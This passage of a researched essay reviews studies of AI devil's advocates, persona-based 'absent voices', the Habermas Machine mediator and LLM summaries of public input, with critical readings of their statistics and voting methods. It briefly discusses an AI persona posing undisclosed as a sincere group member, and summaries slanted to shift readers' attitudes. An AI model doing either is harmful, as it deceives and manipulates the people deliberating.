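Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates used identical words. Afterwards, people who had faced a sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had thought of more reasons for their own position.

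Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it matters what a devil's advocate believes. Some groups knew that the advocate believed the argument, some knew that the advocate didn't, and some didn't know. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate led people to think of more or better solutions to a management problem, but a sincere dissenter who typed the same script did. Nemeth's explanation is that playing a role takes no courage, and that nobody can change the mind of someone who is only acting.

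These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether a group decided correctly, and a scripted dissenter can't answer objections. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) studied groups of three that could keep putting money into a losing course of action. Groups were less inclined to do so when they had a devil's advocate and their members also disagreed from the start. Assigned dissent may therefore work better when it supports real dissenters than when it replaces them.

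### Does the doubt apply to machines?

An AI system told to disagree looks like a clear case of assigned dissent, because it risks nothing by objecting and everyone knows it was set up to do so. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, still hoped that a language model would do better than a person. People who play devil's advocate may argue half-heartedly or worry about being disliked, and a language model would spare them the job.

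Their experiment had 350 people in 120 small groups predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Before discussing each case, the group saw a risk model's prediction. The researchers had deliberately trained this model on biased data so that it predicted poorly for Black defendants with few previous offences. Some groups then talked among themselves. In others, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, objected either to the risk model's prediction or to the majority's initial view. It either asked three short questions at the start or kept replying throughout.

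Of these four versions, only the one that kept challenging the risk model made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% interval from 0.002 to 0.269), which for right-or-wrong predictions is at most about seven percentage points, or half a case out of eight. With four versions to compare, luck could easily produce one result this close to the threshold for significance. This version also didn't significantly reduce groups' reliance on the risk model when the model was wrong.

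If the gain is real, the advocate probably helped by making people look harder at each case. The risk model was right in about 56% of the cases (calculated from the published accuracy rates), so an advocate that always contradicted it argued for the wrong prediction more often than not, and following its conclusions would not have produced the gain. Groups with this advocate had discussions about 200 words longer than groups without one. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information lower than groups in any other condition did, at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate.

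Objecting to the majority had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 wasn't persuasive enough, or that criticism of people's own views made them less willing to talk. Current models argue much better, but that wouldn't solve the second problem. Persistence can also backfire. When the advocate repeated itself, one participant suggested ignoring it: "Let the devil dance by its own." *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) proposes, as a hypothesis rather than a finding, that moderate challenge improves decisions while too much overloads a group.

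Lee and colleagues found more direct signs that people discount a machine's dissent. Their groups of four in South Korea had three "seniors" and one "junior". The junior believed that the seniors would decide on a bonus. After every eight messages, GPT-4o questioned the choice the group was leaning toward. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Across the whole experiment, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time.

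The counterarguments made the discussion more bearable for the juniors. They rated their overall experience 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.8 without the AI system, and one said, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out." This fits Nemeth's point about unanimity, but only 12 juniors used this version, and the decisions hardly changed. When the system instead presented a junior's objection as its own, the juniors felt they had less influence than with no AI system.

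The hiring experiment can't isolate the effect of devil's advocate messages, because Córdova and colleagues combined them with summaries and nudges. A cleaner test would repeat Nemeth's experiments with the same script attributed to either a sincere colleague, a colleague playing devil's advocate or an AI system.

### Absent voices in a climate discussion

Unlike a devil's advocate, who can object to anything, a persona is supposed to raise objections that some real group of people would make. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the personas in *Consensus or Diversity?* from a Dutch survey on climate policy with more than 12,000 participants. Software sorted the answers into clusters, and a language model turned each cluster into a character with a background, motives and typical arguments.

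Sixteen master's students, in groups of four, discussed whether to make homeowners improve their buildings' energy performance and whether to build more wind farms in the North Sea. Each discussion had five rounds. In each round, the students chatted for two and a half minutes, and then the chat froze for half a minute while the AI system posted a message.

Each group discussed two policies, each with a different version of the system. In one discussion, the system chose a persona whose view was missing, showed a card describing that persona and raised objections from its viewpoint, using evidence from a library of documents the researchers had selected. In the other, it used the same library to summarise common ground and suggest compromises.

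Fewer students moved further toward their group's existing leaning with the personas than with the summaries, and more kept their original position. About the same number moved against their group's leaning. With the personas, most groups' average opinion became more moderate, while with the summaries, two of the four groups became more extreme. The clearest shift was in a group where three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start.

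One possible reason is that in a like-minded group, a summary of common ground mostly repeats one side's arguments. But like-minded groups often become more extreme on their own, and this experiment had no groups without an AI system. The summaries may have made those two groups more extreme or only failed to prevent it. The experiment had only four groups, and Xia and colleagues call their findings "descriptive rather than conclusive".

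Students also rated the personas higher than the summaries for balancing the arguments (an average of 5.2 against 4.0) and for easing the pressure to conform (4.5 against 3.9). They said that the personas helped them understand other opinions, taught them more and kept a few people from dominating. They found the summaries better for identifying common ground and saw no clear difference in respect or empathy. All the evidence on discussion quality comes from such ratings, not from the transcripts.

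### An empty chair and 90 recorded voices

Personas have also been tried in a real assembly. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) describe a tool that transcribes a discussion, then has GPT-4o invent three absent people whom the topic affects and write the objections each might raise. Nineteen students used it for half an hour during a three-day assembly on making their campus more sustainable. They had volunteered because they cared about the subject, and no university staff took part.

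One persona, Tony, owned a small business. A delegate concluded that Tony did care about climate change but "can't afford to care about it in that regard". Some groups adopted versions of the personas' questions about the cost to small businesses and recommended them for an expert panel. They rejected most of the other suggested questions, and participants found some too general or redundant. After the first day, students reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them than they had before the assembly. But they had also spent that day in other discussions, and there was no comparison group.

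One delegate warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", a worry Fulay and Roy share. An organiser who can simulate a maintenance worker's views in seconds has less reason to invite a real maintenance worker.

Recordings of real people are an alternative to invented characters. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses voice interviews with 90 people in the United States about the minimum wage and about whether companies should hire domestic applicants first. A user drafts a policy, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 predicts how strongly each interviewee would support it. The user can then click on an interviewee and hear 60 to 90 seconds of that person explaining their view. Agora trains individuals to write policies, so it tests material that a persona could use but not how that material affects a group.

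In an experiment with 44 students, some could hear the interviewees' reasons, while others saw only the predicted levels of support. Those who heard the reasons rated their understanding of other people higher (5.6 compared with 4.7, *d* = 0.82) and acknowledged other views more often in their proposals. Predicted support was about the same in both conditions, at 70–75%. One student without access to the reasons described adding words that "mask the meaning" of a proposal to win support. A proposal can therefore become more popular without addressing anyone's objections.

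The voices in Agora are real, but a language model predicts whether each person would support a policy and picks clips that fit its prediction. If it wrongly predicts that someone opposes the policy, it may play only that person's doubts. The predictions matched interviewees' own votes 82% of the time, but that check covered only the two original proposals, not the many versions that students later wrote.

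### A carbon tax that everybody supports

Suppose a panel of six agrees to tax household fuel at €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide. An AI system might write: "This message is AI-generated and draws on survey answers from 140 tenants who heat with oil. Nobody has mentioned them yet. A household that burns 2,000 litres a year emits about 5.4 tonnes, so it would pay €270 a year. Many of these tenants say they can't replace the boiler because their landlord owns it. How would your plan treat them?"

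The survey is invented, but the message has what a good one needs: a specific group, a source, a sum that members can check and a question they can answer. The panel could keep its tax and still benefit from the message, for example by adding a rebate. If the average household pays €150 and every household gets €150 back, the oil-heated home loses €120 instead of €270. The panel might also require landlords to replace old boilers. The vote would be six to none before and after the message, so the vote count would not show the improvement.

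The system would spoil the message by writing as "Henk", who has always burned oil and thinks climate change is a worry for city people. The panel could easily dismiss this caricature and feel surer of its plan, as people did after facing a devil's advocate. Fulay and Roy cite research showing that language models often caricature groups and predict minority views less accurately. They warn that a poor persona may make participants think less of the view it was meant to support.

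The system could also invent evidence, such as a study showing that a similar tax closed a tenth of village shops, and the panel might weaken a good plan because of it. A library of vetted documents, like the one in the Dutch experiment, makes invented evidence less likely, but members still need to see the source because a model can misreport a real document.

False balance is harder to notice. If each persona gets one message, a view that 1% of the public holds looks as common as one that 40% hold, so the system should mention how common a view is. A small group can still have a strong claim, since the tenants' €270 is the same amount however few of them there are. But the system doesn't need to argue for a rare factual mistake, such as the belief that carbon dioxide doesn't warm the planet. If it must find a new missing view in every round, it may also run out of serious ones, so it should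 be free to stay silent.

The most tempting misuse would be to let "Henk" join the chat as an ordinary member. Nemeth's results suggest that this might work better than a labelled persona, because the others would think Henk sincerely disagreed. But they would be giving weight to a conviction nobody holds and experiences nobody had. If they found out, they might begin to doubt real tenants too. A label may reduce the message's influence, but the panel needs it to judge what kind of evidence it has heard.

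### Who may speak for absent people?

Tenants can choose a delegate, give instructions and complain if the delegate doesn't follow them. They can do none of this with a persona, whose designer decides what it says on their behalf. Fulay and Roy did not ask business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them, but they acknowledge that people with no control over how a tool depicts them may feel misrepresented.

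A persona built on good evidence can reasonably report what people have said, but it has no authority to agree to anything for them. If the panel offers tenants €150 and asks whether that is enough, the system should reply that only the tenants can answer. It should also write "tenants in this survey said" rather than "we". One delegate at the student assembly wanted the tool to drop the characters and just list missing points. Others valued the biographies because they made abstract concerns feel real. A recorded interview can both raise missing points and make them feel real, provided that the speaker has agreed to this use and can object to the editing.

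An overall accuracy score such as Agora's 82% can hide errors about the people who matter most. Suppose that 80 of 90 interviewees support a policy and 10 oppose it. A model that is right about 74 supporters and wrong about everyone else scores 82%, even though it is wrong about every opponent. Guessing that everybody supports the policy would score 89%. Developers should therefore test a model separately on each group it will represent, using answers it wasn't given.

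Organisers should also show the persona's messages to members of the group it represents and ask whether they recognise their own views. Ravi and colleagues recommend getting this kind of feedback from their interviewees. The answers will often differ, because even tenants with the same boiler disagree about carbon taxes, and an accurate message would mention the disagreement. When the missing people are easy to reach, as campus staff usually are, organisers can use a persona to find out whom they left out and then invite them.

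## Can an AI system write a statement that a divided group will endorse?

An AI mediator collects group members' own opinions and lets them vote on the text it proposes, so it doesn't rely on a persona, which can't agree to anything on behalf of the people it portrays. The Habermas Machine did this with thousands of people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators slightly more than half the time, and their opinions moved closer together. But the procedure, rather than the AI, may have caused some of that movement, and critics doubt that the procedure counts as deliberation.

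### From five private opinions to one statement

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named their system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They take his theory to be that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions.

A round takes about 15 minutes. Usually five people consider one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write a private opinion. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. A second, much smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the statements, and software holds an election with these predicted rankings. The system repeats this process to produce several winners.

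The members then rank those winners themselves, and a real election under the same rules picks one. Each member privately writes a critique of it. The system drafts again, using the opinions, the chosen statement and the critiques, and the members vote on the new versions. Finally, they say whether they prefer the winning revision or the winning first draft. In caucus mediation, human mediators also keep people apart, meeting each side in private before proposing anything.

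An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *habermas machine*, reproduces a session about compulsory voting. The winning first draft mostly opposed compulsory voting and suggested that the government raise turnout without coercion, a proposal no member had made. By the end, four of the five members agreed that the government shouldn't fine people for not voting, while the fifth still dissented. A mediator's statement can therefore be a content intervention, because it can introduce a new proposal.

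### Electing a draft

The system grew out of earlier work by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They trained one model on group statements that people had rated highly and another to predict how much a person with a given opinion would agree with a given statement. More than 70% of the time, people preferred the resulting statements to those of models that had only received written instructions, and more than 65% of the time they preferred them to the best opinions that people had written themselves. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent, so the statements depended on what people wrote.

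In that version, the system turned the predicted agreement scores into a single number for each draft:

*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

Here *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the members' predicted scores, and α sets how much the least satisfied members count. Suppose three members would give one draft 7, 7 and 1 out of 7, and another draft 5, 5 and 4. With α = 0, *W* is the ordinary average, and the first draft scores higher, at 5 to 4.7. With α = 2, the second scores higher, at 4.6 to 2.3. But when Bakker and colleagues tried different values of α with real groups, they found no reliable difference in the average or the lowest agreement.

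Adding up scores assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and may reward people who exaggerate. The Habermas Machine therefore uses only rankings, which creates a different difficulty. Suppose Nora, Sam and Lena are discussing whether to close their high street to cars, and the system has written three statements. Two of them, "close it at weekends" and "close it at weekends and review this after a year", are nearly identical.

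| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Weekends | Weekends with review | Leave it open |
| Sam | Weekends with review | Weekends | Leave it open |
| Lena | Leave it open | Weekends | Weekends with review |

If only first choices count, each of the three statements gets one vote. Breaking the tie by lot would leave the street open a third of the time, although two of the three members want to close it at weekends. Without the near-copy, "weekends" would have won by two votes to one. In a group of five, three members who want weekend closures might each pick a different version, and "leave it open" would win outright with two votes.

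The Habermas Machine avoids this by comparing statements in pairs. "Weekends" beats "weekends with review" by two votes to one because Nora and Lena prefer it, and it beats "leave it open" by two to one because Nora and Sam prefer it. It therefore wins, as it would have without the near-copy. This protection matters because the same model writes all 16 drafts from the same opinions, and the software rules out only exact duplicates.

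Sometimes no statement beats all the others. In a group of seven, X might beat Y by 5–2, Y might beat Z by 5–2, and Z might beat X by 4–3. The system uses the Schulze method, which rates a chain of victories by the victory with the fewest votes. The chain from X to Y to Z rates five, because each victory in it has five votes. Z's direct win over X rates four, so X ranks above Z.

These rules are fair only if the predicted votes are accurate. In their 2026 essay on the system, Tessler and colleagues warn that a model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English, whose preferences would then count for less. They suggest letting members see and correct the predictions. Accurate prediction also matters because, when the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated election contributed most to endorsement.

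### Against human mediators

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random to be the mediator. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus for every statement their group preferred. For each of four questions, the other members saw one statement by their mediator and one by the AI system. They preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

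The AI's statements were longer than the human mediators', averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings. But members still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training, so professionals might have done better. The experiment also had no critique round, so it doesn't show what a human mediator could have done after reading the group's objections.

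Another 155 people, who hadn't taken part in the discussions, rated the statements. They found the AI's clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. The paper's abstract says that people rated the AI's statements as more "unbiased", which could wrongly suggest that the raters found them fairer to minorities.

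The evidence for the critique round is stronger. In three more sets of groups, totaling 1,692 people, members preferred the revised statement to the first draft in 68%, 64% and 66% of choices. They might have preferred the revision only because they had worked on it, so the researchers tested another 50 groups. Everyone in these groups wrote critiques, but the system ignored them when writing some of the new statements. Members ranked the statements that used their critiques above those that didn't. Asking everyone in private what is wrong with a draft is a process intervention that any committee could adopt, even without an AI system.

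### Did people come to agree, and why?

Before and after the session, participants said how much they agreed with a sentence such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers then calculated group agreement, the gap between the percentage who agreed and the percentage who disagreed. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, a four-to-one split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

Group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three sets of groups. One person who crosses from the minority to the majority adds 40 points to their group's agreement, so one crossing in every five groups would raise the average by 8 points. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups grew from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30% of rounds and not changing in 60%.

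The measure doesn't show whether people changed their positions for good reasons, and it can fall when a dissenter persuades others. If the only opponent in a four-to-one group persuades one other person, the score falls from 60 to 20. If the opponent persuades three, the score is 60 again, even though the majority has switched sides.

For comparison, 372 people in 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statements, and their agreement did not change. They couldn't talk to one another, though Tessler and colleagues describe this as exchanging views without mediation. The result suggests that group statements increase agreement more than separate opinions do, but it doesn't show how the system compares with a conversation. In the charity experiment, groups that talked without a facilitator ended up much closer together, although they had a financial reason to compromise.

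It isn't clear that an AI system has to write the statement. In the contest with human mediators, opinions converged about as much in the rounds that the human won as in the rounds that the AI won. Tessler and colleagues therefore suggest that caucus mediation may cause the convergence, whoever mediates. The LessWrong explainer, drawing on the paper's supplement, reports that human mediators raised group agreement about as much as the AI did.

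However, the members read both statements in every round, so the AI's text might have influenced them even when they preferred the human's. The analysis was also exploratory. A cleaner experiment would show some groups only human statements and others only AI statements. If both sets of groups converged equally, the AI's main advantage in small groups would be speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds and people needed several minutes.

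### What happened to the minority's view?

Bakker and colleagues give an example, chosen at random from the divisive questions, which shows that a consensus statement can leave out a request most of the group shared. Three people were asked whether Britain should lower its speed limits. One said yes, citing pollution, fuel use and road deaths. Another wanted some of the lower limits, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The third thought the limits were mostly fine. The model's statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It then asked for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how speed affects fuel use and pollution. The statement kept some of the reasons given by the two people who wanted lower limits of some kind, but it didn't ask for lower limits.

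The Habermas Machine researchers estimated how much weight a group statement gave to the minority's opinions. They used software that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. For each proposal, they converted one sentence in favour and one against, then drew a line between the two resulting points. A text's position along this line indicates its stance.

Suppose the line runs from 0 to 100, with the majority's opinions at 80 and the minority's at 20. A statement at 50 would give both sides equal weight. On average, minorities made up 29% of their groups. First drafts gave them a weight of 0.29, matching their share of the group, and revised statements gave them 0.36. In this example, the critiques would move the statement from about 63 to 58.

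That is a modest shift in the minority's favour, and the measure is rough. The software's scores for people's opinions correlated at only 0.64 with the positions those people reported. A statement can also score near the middle because it says very little. The outside raters' judgments don't resolve this, because they rated only statements written without a critique round. Researchers could ask members of the minority whether the revised statement includes the point they most wanted to make.

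The text moved slightly towards the minority, but people's opinions moved towards the majority. The initial majority grew in 29–32% of rounds, depending on the set of groups, and the minority grew in 20–26%. Perhaps the majority had better arguments, or the group statement made it obvious to the others that they were outnumbered. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved further towards the majority when more of the statements they saw leaned that way.

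### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from a website that recruits people for paid studies. To test the system on a more representative sample, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies. The foundation recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony.

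Group agreement rose again. Because every group considered the same nine questions, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
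| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and weaker for the other three. Chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as the weaker ones in over a third of experiments with nine independent questions. Views on Brexit did not change.

A minority position on asylum became the majority position after about 20 minutes of discussion. A government that commissioned such an assembly would need to know whether the members' reasons or the AI system caused the change. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved towards a position when more of their statements favoured it. They found no significant relationship and concluded that bias in the system had not caused the shifts.

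That conclusion is too strong. Based on the published standard error, the effect could be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.25, a range that includes zero but lies mostly on the side that would indicate steering. The check also measures only a statement's overall stance, so it would not detect a system that kept choosing one side's best arguments and the other side's worst. And no comparison group discussed the same nine questions without the system.

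### Does endorsement show that people deliberated?

The philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that people who sit alone and exchange text with a machine aren't deliberating. He thinks people learn to understand and respect their opponents by disagreeing with them directly. The experiments didn't measure whether members' attitudes towards one another changed.

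Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes the related objection that the system takes people's preferences as given and looks for a text that satisfies them. But deliberation is supposed to make people justify their preferences and perhaps revise them. Group members take part only four times, twice to write and twice to judge statements, and can never answer one another. Palomo Hernández also thinks the system's name misrepresents Habermas, who wanted speakers to be open to agreement but called consensus "unattainable".

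The hotel example shows what could go wrong when members can't answer one another. Suppose Chloe writes in her private opinion that the harbour hotel's lift is broken. If the statement mentions this, Ana and Ben learn about it, but they can't ask her how she knows. If the system predicts that Ana and Ben would prefer a statement that leaves out the lift, that statement could win the simulated election two votes to one. Chloe could object in her critique, but the revised statement would face the same kind of vote.

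In their essay, Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, and they would leave other parts of deliberation, such as managing a live discussion, to people or separate systems. But they argue that privacy also has advantages, because people may be more honest when nobody can judge them. A cheap procedure could also include many people who are affected by a decision but would never get a seat in an assembly. They consider it an open empirical question whether a good and lasting agreement requires personal contact.

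They also deny that common ground has to mean consensus. A statement could describe both what the group agrees on and what it disagrees on, which people could then use as a starting point for further talks. This partly answers Palomo Hernández, who claims that the system can't end with irreconcilable positions. But the system selects the statements it predicts members will rank highly, so it will select an accurate description of their disagreement only if it predicts they will like it.

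People may also endorse a statement because of who wrote it. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, MINT's short summary of a reply by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design and thought it more objective than it was. Researchers could test this by giving groups the same statements and telling some groups that a person wrote them and others that an AI system did.

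Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, offers a way to test the broader objection. Members' rankings can't show whether they reasoned their way to common ground or the system found wording that they could all accept. Flechtner proposes using the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after a discussion, participants rate 20 to 40 considerations, such as "closing the street would hurt shops", and rank several policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how closely their ratings of the considerations correlate and how closely their rankings of the policies do. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations. These invented pairs show how it works:

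| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on policies | Gap | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar views, similar choices | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Opposed views, opposed choices | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Unrelated views, similar choices | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The second pair scores as well as the first because their disagreement about policy matches their disagreement about what matters. If the Habermas Machine only supplied acceptable wording, groups would start to look like the third pair. The index would then fall while agreement rose. In twelve human assemblies, the index rose by about 0.1 on average.

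The index has its own weakness, because people can have good but different reasons for the same choice. One resident may want to close the high street to keep children safe and another to help the cafés. Many groups act on agreements like this, but they would score lower on the index. It would therefore work best alongside a direct question about whether each member can explain the others' reasons.

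### Newer models and larger groups

The Habermas Machine runs on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and the experiments date from 2023. At the time, its small prediction model predicted people's rankings more accurately than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model with no special training for the task. This may not be true of current models. A model that writes better might also beat human mediators by more than 56 to 44, but group members still wouldn't be able to reply to one another.

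Later studies changed the procedure or the task, so they don't show whether the original results hold with newer models. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested a Habermas-style method with Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. Raising the number of candidate statements from 1 to 50 did not clearly improve the results, but language models scored the statements and no group of people voted on them. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) describes an experiment with human participants and GPT-5. Each participant played a seller in a dispute with an AI buyer, with an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediator could interrupt the chat, so the task was closer to live facilitation than to drafting a group statement.

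*Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that requires even less of its users. Each person has an AI representative that writes candidate statements and ranks everyone else's, and the system picks the winner using the Schulze method. Users can edit or withdraw what their representative writes, which triggers a new count.

Flechtner gives a reason to check AI representatives like Habermolt's carefully. In 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, the agents' initial views were only about a third as far apart as those of people in real assemblies. Giving the agents personas based on real survey answers made them more diverse but did not raise the Deliberative Reason Index. The finding only partly applies to Habermolt's representatives, because they don't have to discuss an issue as Flechtner's agents did. A direct check would be to have some users rank the statements themselves and compare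 their rankings with their representatives'.

The Habermas Machine has been tested only in groups of up to five, and Tessler and colleagues warn that larger groups might endorse short, bland statements. For 1,000 residents, they suggest dividing people into 100 tables of ten and finding common ground at each table. The system would then combine the tables' statements ten at a time, and combine the ten results into one statement.

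Suppose 20 of the residents use wheelchairs and sit at different tables, two in each cluster. If a statement has a 50% chance of keeping a point that one in ten of its sources raises, their concern would appear in the statements from about ten tables. If each of those tables were in a different cluster, the concern would appear in about five of the ten statements in the last round. If the chance is only 20%, it would appear in the statements from about four tables and, on average, in fewer than one of the last ten. Residents could still find out where it disappeared by reading the statements from every stage.

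## Do AI summaries of large discussions represent minority views?

Language models now write summaries of large discussions in minutes, but they tend to represent unusual opinions less fully than common ones. Telling a model to treat everyone equally doesn't solve the problem. A thousand residents can't read one another's opinions in an evening, and the officials who consult them seldom have time to either, so most of them will read a summary. The choice of what to include determines which views they learn about, even if every sentence in the summary is true. Organisers can also publish a summary without asking the people it describes, whereas a group can reject a statement that an AI system drafts for its endorsement.

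### Four kinds of error

Suppose a town asks whether to close its high street to cars and receives 100 comments. Eighty support the closure because they expect cleaner air and safer walks to school. Fifteen oppose it because they think shops will lose customers who drive. The other five come from disabled people who would accept the closure only if they could still park there. A model might write:

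"Residents are divided over closing the high street. Many expect cleaner air and safer walks to school. Others, including disabled people, would like more parking for customers."

The word "divided" gets the proportions wrong, since supporters outnumber opponents by more than five to one. The last sentence misstates the view of the 15 opponents, who didn't ask for more parking. It also attributes their concern about customers to the disabled residents, and it omits the condition that those residents did set. A better summary needs only 13 more words:

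"Of 100 comments, 80 support the closure, mostly for cleaner air and safer walks to school. Fifteen oppose it over fears that shops will lose customers who drive. Five, from disabled people, accept it only if they can still park there."

The five comments take up a third of this summary. If length were proportional to support, they would get two words, which is too few to state a condition. A fair summary can use numbers to show how common each view is and as many words as needed to explain it. But the numbers cover only people who chose to write in, so the 80% who support the closure may not represent 80% of the town.

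### The same facts, selected differently

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a summary can change readers' attitudes solely through its selection of information. In the preregistered experiment, 2,004 American adults looked at a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. About four in five participants also saw a summary of roughly 100 words by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary contained only information already on the page.

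On a six-point scale, the summaries of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than no summary did (*d* = 0.25), and the summaries of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable (*d* = 0.27). People who saw opposite summaries of the same 12 results therefore differed by about 0.78 points on average. The summaries of harms also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while the summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

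No condition had a balanced summary or one written by a person, so the effect may have little to do with AI. Participants also couldn't click on the results to read more, but people who read a summary of a consultation may not even have the short extracts these participants saw. The experiment shows what a deliberately slanted summary can do, but it didn't measure how often ordinary summaries are slanted.

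### Eighteen models and 3,000 opinions

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), Zhu, Yang and colleagues collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions. Five questions asked people to take a side, such as on whether to accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed their lives. Eighteen language models then summarised 10 to 300 answers at a time. The models ranged from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since replaced, to very small open models.

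To learn how people judge such summaries, Zhu and colleagues recruited another 4,500 participants. Each participant wrote an opinion on one of the questions and then read a summary of other people's answers. Participants rated how well the summary reflected their own perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts how well a summary represents a given opinion.

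The predicted ratings for representation had a correlation of 0.50 with people's actual ratings, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation. General-purpose language models did worse, with no correlation above 0.4. Predictions this weak can't reliably show whether a summary represents a particular person. They are more useful when averaged over hundreds of opinions, provided that their errors aren't systematically biased against unusual opinions.

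For two of the questions, on tariffs and on AI, the researchers asked 1,000 new people per question whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented those who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. These gaps look small because the scale compresses the ratings, turning 1 out of 5 into 0.25 and 5 out of 5 into 0.75. A gap of 0.08 equals roughly 0.6 points on the original five-point scale.

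People can be wrong about whether they belong to a minority, so for all ten questions the researchers also used software to pick out the answers that differed most in meaning from the rest. The average gap between these answers and the rest was 0.036, or about 0.3 rating points, and it hardly varied between models. The gap between randomly chosen groups of answers was 0.001. Zhu and colleagues describe the first gap as 34 times the second, but the ratio is large mainly because the second gap is almost zero.

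The pattern is consistent but hard to interpret. An answer may be unusual because it expresses a rare view or because it is off topic, and a good summary would leave out off-topic answers. The study included no summaries written by people, and people might have neglected minorities just as much. An average also doesn't show whether models omit a few people entirely or represent many people a little less fully.

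The paper's abstract also warns that summaries are sensitive to the order of the comments, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats the warning. The results in Zhu and colleagues' appendix do not support it. They tested GPT-5 mini and one Qwen model on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found that no position in the list had a consistent advantage. The test could still miss order effects if summaries change with each reshuffle but don't favour the top or bottom of the list.

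### Lost in the middle of a debate

Order matters more in parliamentary debates, at least for some models. Readers of a debate summary also need to know who said what, which the usual scoring methods largely ignore. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, illustrate this with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste and Ringo prefers pastries. They scored four summaries, first as a whole and then speaker by speaker:

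| Summary | Scored as a whole | Scored by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The usual method puts the accurate paraphrase last. Scoring by speaker puts it ahead of the two bad summaries, though not by much.

To score real summaries this way, the researchers gave a language model only the summary and had it reconstruct what each speaker had argued. They compared each reconstruction with the original speech. If the model could not reconstruct any of a speaker's argument, the summary had omitted that speaker. Three experts checked reconstructions for 30 speakers, and 96% of their judgments were favourable.

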